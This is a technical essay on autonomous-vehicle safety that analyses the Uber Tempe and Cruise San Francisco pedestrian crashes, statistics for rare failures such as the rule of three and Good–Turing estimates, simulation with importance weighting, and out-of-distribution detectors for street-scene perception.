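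Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. However, Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

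The Board listed two other contributing factors. The pedestrian, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed where there was no crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently. The Board does not assign blame or legal liability, and putting the operator's distraction first does not excuse the software's failures. It regards failures as normal in a system under development and expects the company to have other protections. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but its software first alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact. An attentive driver with the 2.5-second reaction time assumed in the Tesla example could not have responded to that alert in time.

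### What Uber changed, and what its simulation can prove

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, with two operators per car and Volvo's emergency braking active. Its updated software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe.

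The company reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but at the time it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). A faster car has to respond to objects much farther away, where its measurements are less certain, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph (72 km/h) of the Tempe route.

At the Board's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The newer version labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to Uber, this version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

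The simulation shows that the recorded data contained enough information to avoid her, but it does not show which change was responsible. The NTSB notes that the software included other changes. Since the new version labelled her correctly, the simulation provides little evidence about whether keeping the tracking history would have prevented the crash if the labels had remained unstable. Engineers could test that by replaying the same data and changing the label at random in every frame.

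The developers also knew about this crash when they revised the software, so success in a replay of it is weaker evidence than success on an encounter they had never examined. A single replay also can't measure false alarms, because software that braked for every object beside the road would have passed too. A more convincing test would vary the person's speed, angle and appearance, and count unnecessary braking over many ordinary drives.

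Recorded data also can't show what the sensors would detect after the simulated car brakes, because the car is no longer where the real one was. To simulate the rest of the encounter, engineers have to generate new sensor data, which may be easier to interpret than real measurements.

### Avoiding obstacles without naming them

A tracker that keeps an object's history when its label changes needs another way to decide whether two measurements belong to the same object. One option is to check whether the object could have moved that far in the time between them. In half a second, a person can easily walk 0.8 metres but cannot cover 10 metres. If the software wrongly joins a pedestrian to a parked van 3 metres away, it may calculate that the van is moving at 6 metres a second. The tracker therefore still needs to discard history when a movement is implausible, but not merely because the label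 has changed.

Another approach, the occupancy grid, works without classifying objects. It divides the area around the car into small cells and estimates whether each is free, occupied or unknown. A dynamic grid also estimates how the contents of each cell are moving. The car can then avoid any space likely to be occupied when it arrives, whether by a person, a bicycle or a kind of object absent from the classifier's training data.

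Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, tested how well this works for objects without labels. They gave their model labels for vehicles only, so pedestrians and cyclists were unrecognised objects to it. The model used one second of lidar and camera data to forecast the next 2.5 seconds. It marked as occupied 65.7% of the cells that moving vehicles occupied (its recall), but only 18% for moving pedestrians and 16.8% for moving cyclists.

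Much of this difference may come from size. The cells were 25 centimetres wide, so a person half a metre across fills about four of them and a typical car about 130. Pedestrians also move slowly, so they are harder to tell from fixed objects. If the grid shows a walking person as stationary, this is the same error as in Tempe, because a stationary object beside the lane does not seem to require braking.

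Asghar and colleagues improved the results considerably by adding a training step. They moved the contents of the current grid forward using the model's predicted motion, and trained the model to make the result match what happened next. Without this step, recall was 1.6% for pedestrians and 10.5% for cyclists. The scores count grid cells, so 18% recall for pedestrians does not mean that the model missed 82% of them, but it is still a poor result for the people who most need protection.

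Other studies also suggest that motion information helps. *UniOcc* (2025) added the measured motion of each cell to an existing forecasting model and improved its predictions on two driving datasets. The gains were larger when the score weighted every class equally, which suggests that moving objects benefited most. *UnO* (2024) learned occupancy from later lidar measurements instead of human labels. At the same precision, it found more of the space occupied by strollers, bicyclists and motorcyclists than previous models of this kind. Training without labels lets a model learn from objects that annotators have no category for.

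Software that uses history can also carry old errors forward. In *OccStress*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five models that forecast occupancy from a sequence of past grids. In some tests they corrupted only the older grids and left the current one intact, to see whether old errors still affected the forecast. In others they changed the labels but kept the shapes in place, much as happened in Tempe. Wrong inputs substantially affected the models, and good accuracy on clean data was not enough to show that a model was robust. Engineers who keep more history therefore also need to test how quickly the software recovers from a mistake in it.

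Better forecasts can lead to safer plans. In *GEM* (2026), a planner using occupancy forecasts had an average collision rate of 0.16%, compared with 0.29% for an earlier model. But an average over ordinary traffic is little evidence of how a planner handles rare obstacles. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that occupancy models can also miss unfamiliar objects, because they too learn from a limited set of scenes. A grid without labels also cannot distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a small animal. To avoid stopping hard for harmless things, the car still needs labels or a cautious response such as gentle braking.

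*If It Moves, Radar Knows* (2026) proposes a radar method for detecting moving objects of any class. A single radar measurement gives an object's speed directly, but only its speed towards or away from the sensor. In Tempe, radar was the first sensor to detect the woman, but at that moment she was walking almost at right angles to its beam. Once the car's own motion is subtracted, her speed along the beam was only about 0.1 metres a second, so radar too would have needed her successive positions to show that she was crossing.

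## The Cruise crash in San Francisco and the statistics of rare events

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

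Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of the technical one redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) used the same material and reached harsher conclusions about the taxi's design.

### Before the taxi hit her

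The taxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left had been waiting at a red light. Both drove off when it turned green. The pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the taxi's lane, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | On the road | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
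| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | Tracks her, soon predicts that she will cross its lane |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | No response, speed 28 km/h |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The Nissan carries her, then throws her off | Loses and regains track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands about 6.6 m ahead of the taxi | No response |
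| −0.25 | | Brakes and steers away from "occupied space" |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | The taxi is dragging her | Detects a wheel problem and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | |

A lidar detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, and the software labelled her correctly until after the Nissan's impact. But the software compared the predicted paths of other road users only with the taxi's own path, so it did not check whether the Nissan might hit her, although it had the information to do so.

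Sources disagree on whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would just have prevented contact. Koopman correctly concludes that an immediate reaction to her presence in the lane would have been enough, but she landed only 0.78 seconds before impact, so the software would have had no time to recognise her. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and Exponent considers that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

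The better opportunity came two seconds earlier, when the Nissan struck her in view of the taxi's cameras. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that if the taxi had started braking at a gentle 2 m/s² half a second after that impact, it would have needed about 15.5 metres to stop and had about 19. Exponent writes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline of 0.78 seconds. Exponent does count the taxi's failure to anticipate her return to the lane as a contributing factor.

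Koopman also criticises the taxi for speeding up earlier, from about 9 to 22 km/h, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It sped up because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks, and a slower taxi would have had more room when things went wrong.

### Why the taxi moved again

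A separate part of the software, the collision detection system, used the positions of tracked objects just before an impact to work out where on the taxi it had occurred. At that moment the lidars detected little of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.

The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but its response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane, out of traffic. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not register the spot as a valid place to stop and drove on to find another.

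The dragging apparently needed both errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that one impact in twenty of this kind led to a wrong location and one stretch of road in fifty had such a map error. The two would then coincide once in a thousand impacts. Engineers who tested the two parts separately could have found a modest error rate in each without learning that the two errors together could cause the car to drag someone.

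A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. At 3.8 seconds, a wheel spun because her body was resisting the taxi's movement. Two seconds later, a check meant for mechanical faults stopped the taxi because the wheels had turned by different amounts. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

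A better pedestrian classifier would not have prevented the second movement. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person, so Exponent rules out the unstable label as a cause. This differs from the Tempe crash, where a changing label had erased the record of where a pedestrian was going. The San Francisco software had the pedestrian's position wrong, and it did not connect the wheel spin, the legs and the impact with her, although she had disappeared only a few seconds before.

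### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, the software could make the car pull over when it should stay put. Cruise said that with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. The filing does not explain how the new version determines that someone may be under the car. The recall covers only what happens after a collision, so it does not address the taxi's failure to predict that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

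*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a follow-up to Koopman's first analysis, describes a simpler safeguard. The taxi could have waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a few minutes.

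Outsiders can learn from a rare failure only if the company describes it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had tried to show officials a full video but had not mentioned the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in several meetings. The firm did not find that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators.

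### The rule of three

Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often this might happen again. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives a rate of one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Could the company have found the problem earlier by driving more?

A short derivation gives the answer. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

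(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With any higher rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

Five million miles without a pedestrian injury therefore put an upper bound on the injury rate of one per 1.7 million miles. The dragging failure, by Cruise's later estimate, was 6 to 60 times rarer than that, so the clean record was no evidence against it. By the same formula, a fleet must drive about three times the average distance between occurrences of a failure to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. For the dragging failure, that distance is 30 million to 300 million miles.

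In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

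Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. The relative standard error of a count of x events is about 1/√x, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for zero failures. Kalra and Paddock used the bell curve for the larger calculation, but it is a good approximation with 96 expected deaths.

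The assumptions behind the trials are a bigger problem. Miles driven on quiet, sunny roads are weak evidence of safety in a wet city centre, for the reasons given in the first section. After a software update, the old miles may no longer count, because the new version may have faults that the old one lacked. If a company started again from zero after each update, it might never reach 275 million miles.

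### How much remains unseen

The rule of three applies to a failure that somebody has defined and counted. Engineers also want to know how often a car will meet something that is not yet on any list. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimator for this while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it is still the most popular estimator of the "missing mass", the total probability of everything absent from a sample.

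Imagine that a company has recorded 1,000 odd events on the road and sorted them into types, and that 150 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next odd event will be of a new type is

number of types seen once / number of events = 150 / 1,000 = 15%

The reason is that any of the 1,000 records could have arrived last. It would then have been of a new type only if no other record shared its type, which is true of 150 of them. If the next event comes from the same source, it should be of a new type about 15% of the time.

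Let pᵢ be the probability that an odd event is of type i. The chance that the next event is of a type missing from the first n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs from the first sum only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, and that factor is close to 1 for rare types. The number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, therefore estimates the chance that the next event is of a new type, even when the individual probabilities and the number of types are unknown.

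The 15% applies only to odd events, so a car that meets one every 10,000 miles would meet a new type about every 67,000 miles. The estimate doesn't predict whether the new type will be a mattress on the road or a person under the car.

It also depends heavily on what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the method to cover situations with too few examples as well as those with none, and tested it on data from body-worn motion sensors. There were 14 situations when they were distinguished only by activity, such as walking or cycling. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number to 78, and the share of poorly covered situations rose too. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. The paper found about the same share among diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions,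 though a high share is to be expected with so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses.

Whether the Cruise crash was familiar or unprecedented depends on how narrowly engineers define its type. A crash of the type "another vehicle hits a pedestrian nearby" will happen sooner or later in a large city, while one of the type "a pedestrian lies in front of the bumper with one leg raised towards the next lane, where the map is wrong" may happen once in the life of a company. Engineers have to define types narrowly enough to separate situations that the car handles differently, and they often discover which details matter only after a crash.

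### Why fixing known failures yields less and less

A common way to improve a driving system is to drive until it fails, fix the failure and drive on. How well this works depends on how the failures are distributed. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows this with two imaginary cars. Each car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles.

One car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles, the testers see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The other car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. In a billion miles, its testers also see about 1,000 surprises, but almost all are different, and together they make up only 1% of the possible ones. After the testers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. To double that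 distance, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles.

The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes these cars. After a billion miles, the car with 100 possible surprises would have almost no types seen only once, so its estimate is close to zero. For the car with 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 recorded surprises would be unique, so its estimate is 99%. A team that keeps a careful list of failures can therefore check whether it is running out of new types.

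Real roads probably have a mixture of common and rare surprises. The next table uses a hypothetical mixture of ten types that each occur once in 10 million miles, 1,000 that each occur once in a billion, and 100,000 that each occur once in 100 billion. Each of these three groups initially causes one surprise per million miles. If a type occurs once every m miles on average, the chance that it is still unseen, and so unfixed, after T miles is e^(−T/m).

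| Test miles | Common types | Rare types | Very rare types | Surprises per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 million | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| 100 million | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 1 billion | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| 10 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first 10 million miles reduce the rate of surprises by 0.64 per million miles. Reducing it by another 0.46 takes 90 million more miles, and the last step in the table, which reduces it by about as much, takes 9 billion. This is the long tail, or heavy tail, a very large number of individually improbable events that together make up a substantial share of the risk. Koopman called the resulting limit a ceiling in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a tail, finding enough of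 the unknown hazards before deployment may cost more than any company can afford.

The table assumes that every repair works. In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts this for systems in which one network does most of the driving, and cites an unsuccessful attempt to train Waymo's taxis to stop for school buses.

There are also reasons to be less pessimistic. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail of dangerous road events is, and Koopman put a question mark after the term in his 2018 slides. A repair can also cover more than the case that prompted it. For example, a rule against moving with someone under the car applies however the person got there. And a car may handle a new event correctly. The Cruise taxi had lost track of the pedestrian but still braked because something unidentified was in its way.

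### Simulating what rarely happens

A simulator can produce rare events on demand, but simulating everyday traffic wastes most of this advantage. In the DeepMind study *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) warn that random testing can miss failures entirely, and they propose searching for failures deliberately. However, a simulation filled with disasters no longer shows how often they happen in real traffic.

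The importance weights from the first section solve this problem. In an invented example, a car beside the taxi throws someone into the taxi's lane in one of every 10 million encounters, and the taxi fails in half of these cases. The true failure rate is then 5 in 100 million encounters. An engineer who simulates 10,000 ordinary encounters will almost certainly see no failures.

Now the engineer makes the event occur in one encounter out of ten. Among 10,000 simulated encounters, about 1,000 contain it and about 500 end in failure. Each failure gets the weight

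w = real probability / simulated probability = 10⁻⁷ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

The estimated rate is 500 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the true value. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. The same precision would have required around 10 billion ordinary encounters.

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this principle to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to choose dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, using real driving data as the reference for normal behaviour. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its manoeuvres. If a vehicle brakes hard with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, and then cuts in with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.002, the run counts for 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth. Many small interventions would make these products vary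 greatly and the estimate noisy, so it helps to intervene only at critical moments. They also tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

The weights guarantee a correct average only for the simulated world. If the simulator's designers assume that an event is ten times rarer than it is, the estimated risk from that event will be ten times too low. If they leave the event out, no weighting can correct for the omission, just as none could correct for the foggy images missing from the test set in the first section.

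Some omissions follow from reasonable choices, such as ending each simulation run at the first collision when the aim is to count collisions. A simulator built this way would never have shown a taxi dragging someone, because the dragging began after two collisions, the first of which did not involve the taxi.

Cruise's simulator could evidently represent comparable situations, because the company used it after the crash to estimate the recurrence rate. Nobody had asked about such situations before the crash. Even afterwards, Koopman reports, some employees interviewed by Quinn Emanuel described tracking a pedestrian through such an incident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

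Engineers can avoid part of this problem by starting from the harm instead of its cause. They can test whether the taxi ever drives off with a person beneath it without having to imagine the Nissan's part in the crash. Sixteen positions under and around the car, four postures, and either a correct or a faulty map make 128 combinations, which a team could test with a dummy in a few days. The same approach suggests a design that Koopman calls a doer and a checker, in which a complicated program drives and a simple one, built to a higher safety standard, can veto its actions. A checker that forbade movement after any unexplained impact would sometimes leave a taxi stopped in the road after hitting a traffic cone.

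The taxi could then ask a person for help. In his 2026 essay, Koopman considers remote assistants indispensable for rare events. But he adds that the car must first detect that it needs help, and that machine-learning models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The Cruise taxi had diagnosed a side impact and had a procedure for it, so nothing prompted it to wait for help.

### A low average rate and an unforeseen failure

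Despite this crash, the best-known evidence suggests that driverless taxis are less dangerous than human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of January 2025. In a peer-reviewed study published that year, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates over these miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, a statistically significant reduction. None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more frequent than with human drivers. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

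Waymo's own staff conducted the study, although they took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human figures are estimates, and many injuries are never reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite research suggesting that official figures miss about a quarter of them. But errors of this size could not account for a 92% difference.

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even if driverless cars caused no deaths over that distance, it would be weak evidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

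A different objection is that a better average may not justify particular injuries. *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares the problem to drug trials, where a company whose new cancer drug harms patients cannot avoid regulation by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. The objection is persuasive when the machine injures someone a human driver would not have injured. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman in San Francisco, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

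A good average can hide this kind of failure, just as it could hide crashes in glare in the Tesla example. Cruise estimated one serious failure every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would have 1 to 10 injuries annually from this fault. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock. If the fleet otherwise had 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, the fault would raise its total from about 15 to between 16 and 25. The fleet would still be far safer than human drivers on average, and nobody could detect the fault from the total.

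## Detecting objects that the training data did not contain

Nobody can list every object that a car will meet, so engineers also try to build monitors, called out-of-distribution detectors, that detect when something in view is unlike the training data. Researchers test these monitors on street images with animals, lost cargo and other unusual objects. On one well-known benchmark, the best average precision rose from 85.5% in 2021 to 96.6% in 2026. Yet such objects are so rare on real roads that almost every alarm from a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would be false.

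### A tiger labelled as a person

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street image with a tiger pasted into it. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. The network had learned its classes from Cityscapes, which has no animal classes.

Such a network calculates a raw score z_k for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

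p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The network's class probabilities always add up to one, and none of them stands for "something else". Training rewards the network for separating people from cars and roads, but not for spreading the probability evenly when an image shows a tiger.

A network's confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. Many networks consist of parts that are each linear over some range of inputs, so along a straight line leading away from the training data, the raw scores eventually change at a constant rate. The gap between the top two scores then usually keeps growing. With two classes, the higher probability is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 5, which the network might reach ten times as far out, gives 99.3%. Pixel values have limits, which also limits how far a real image can be from the training data, but a gap of 5 is not unusual.

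### Three scores for unfamiliar objects

The simplest outlier score is one minus the highest class probability. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, still use it as the first step of a much more elaborate method. A second score, the energy, also takes account of how large the raw scores are:

E = −log Σ_k e^(z_k)

Familiar objects tend to produce at least one large raw score and therefore a strongly negative energy. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar object.

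The third score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the features from which the network calculates its raw scores. Engineers record the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix S_c of these features for each class c in the training data. The distance of a new feature vector f from class c is

d_c = √((f − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

and the outlier score is the distance to the nearest class. The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for less if the feature normally varies a lot within the class.

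In an invented example, a network has two features and three classes. Among pedestrians in the training data, the features vary independently, with means of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Pedestrians are the nearest class for both objects in the table.

| | Ordinary pedestrian | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist, car | 8, 3, 1 | 2, −3, −5 |
| Highest class probability | 99.2% | 99.2% |
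| Energy | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| Features | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 4 |

The probabilities are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, and subtracting 6 from every score leaves those differences unchanged. The energy does separate the two objects. The Mahalanobis distance also separates them, although both lie exactly 2 units from the pedestrian mean, because it measures distance in standard deviations. The ordinary pedestrian is one standard deviation from the mean in the first feature, while the unfamiliar object is four standard deviations away in the second.

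The example makes the last two scores look more reliable than they are. If the raw scores grow with distance from the training data, a very strange object can have a lower energy than a pedestrian. The Mahalanobis distance avoids that problem but depends on what information the features preserve. A network that only has to distinguish people from vehicles may keep features that indicate an upright, narrow shape and discard those that distinguish a person from a kangaroo.

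Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to a network's output probabilities instead of its internal features. They discarded the label of any pixel that lay too far from its predicted class. This greatly reduced errors among the remaining labels, even on images from other datasets, but left part of each image unlabelled. Their example safety requirement allows up to half the pixels to go unlabelled, and a planner would still need information about whether the vehicle could drive through those areas.

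### Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

The Fishyscapes benchmark has three test sets. The first consists of 1,000 Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from a general photograph collection. The second uses pasted-in objects from the web, with replacements planned every three months so that developers could not tune a method to particular objects. A monitor might do well on both by detecting traces of the pasting, so the third set contains 275 real images from Lost and Found, an older dataset of small hazards on German roads.

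The benchmark ranks all pixels by outlier score and calculates the average precision, much as for boxes. It also reports the false-alarm rate at the threshold that finds 95% of the anomalous pixels. In 2019, scoring pixels by their highest class probability gave an average precision of 1.8% on the real images, compared with 0.3% for a random ranking. The best method reached 34.3%, but had a false-alarm rate of 47.4% and was worse at its ordinary task of labelling familiar objects.

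Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, added more varied real images and kept the labels secret. Their anomaly track has 100 web images with 26 kinds of object absent from Cityscapes, such as unusual vehicles and animals. Their obstacle track has 327 images with 31 kinds of object on the road, and scores only the road area. The table combines their results with later ones listed by Mu and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

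| Method | Anomaly track, average precision | False alarms | Obstacle track, average precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| Maximised entropy (best in 2021) | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

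The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain class probability on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since an unfamiliar road surface is also far from the training data. Entropy maximisation trains the network on additional images of objects outside the known classes, teaching it to spread its probabilities evenly across the known classes when it sees such objects. Most of the progress on the anomaly track came before 2025, and little room for improvement remains.

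A method can score well on pixels and still miss many objects, because one large animal contains more pixels than dozens of small boxes. When Chan and colleagues counted connected regions and required an overlap of one half, the best method of 2021 missed 115 of the 262 anomalies and marked 421 regions in which at most half of the pixels were anomalous. On the obstacle track, it missed 177 of 388 obstacles.

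Developers often train monitors on street scenes with objects pasted in from unrelated photographs, so the monitors learn to react to unusual textures. They can therefore miss a familiar object in a hazardous place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. To train LARAD to detect such hazards, Mu and colleagues cut familiar objects out of Cityscapes images and placed them on the road, producing more than 6,000 training pictures. LARAD is weaker on tiny isolated objects. On Fishyscapes' Lost and Found images, its average precision was 77.8%, compared with 93.6% for another method, PixOOD.

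### Monitoring boxes, pixels or whole images

The benchmarks above score every pixel, but a pedestrian detector produces boxes. Engineers can calculate any of the three outlier scores for each box with little computation. However, the detector is trained to treat everything outside its classes as background, so it may not draw a box around an unfamiliar object, and without a box to score, the monitor cannot flag the object.

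Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, show that the usual benchmark for per-box monitors does not penalise them when the detector misses an unfamiliar object, such as a camel. The benchmark runs a detector on images that should contain only unfamiliar objects. In one set, a detector trained on BDD100K produced no box above its threshold in 59% of the images, so published results for that set rested on the other 41%. Montoya and colleagues also found that detectors located unfamiliar objects more easily if these resembled a known class, but then more often mistook them for that class. A per-box monitor is therefore best suited to cases such as a fox that the detector has labelled as a dog.

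A per-pixel monitor also gives a score to an object that the training data did not contain, such as a camel. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues warn in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* that pixel thresholds are difficult to choose and that the results are often fragmented, with many false alarms. The false alarms are worse than benchmarks suggest, because most benchmarks ignore everything beside the road.

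de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, measured the difference with a smaller version of PixOOD. On Lost and Found, its average precision was 87.5% when they scored only the road region and 0.2% when they scored the whole image. Anomalies make up about 0.12% of the pixels, so 0.2% is hardly better than a random ranking. The labels may exaggerate the collapse. Blum and colleagues point out that the original annotators marked only the hazards and a rough outline of the road, so a truly unusual object in a front garden would count as a false alarm. A car could also restrict the monitor to the road, but it would first have to find the road correctly, and a deer about to leave the verge would be outside the region.

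A whole-image monitor produces one score per frame. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, averaged a network's features over each image and estimated how common the result was among Cityscapes images. At the threshold that caught 95% of ACDC's bad-weather images, the false-alarm rate was 0.3%. The rate was almost as low, at 0.6%, when the threshold was set to catch 95% of images from A2D2, a German dataset that they included as a minor change of setting. The monitor may therefore have responded to a different camera or place as much as to the weather.

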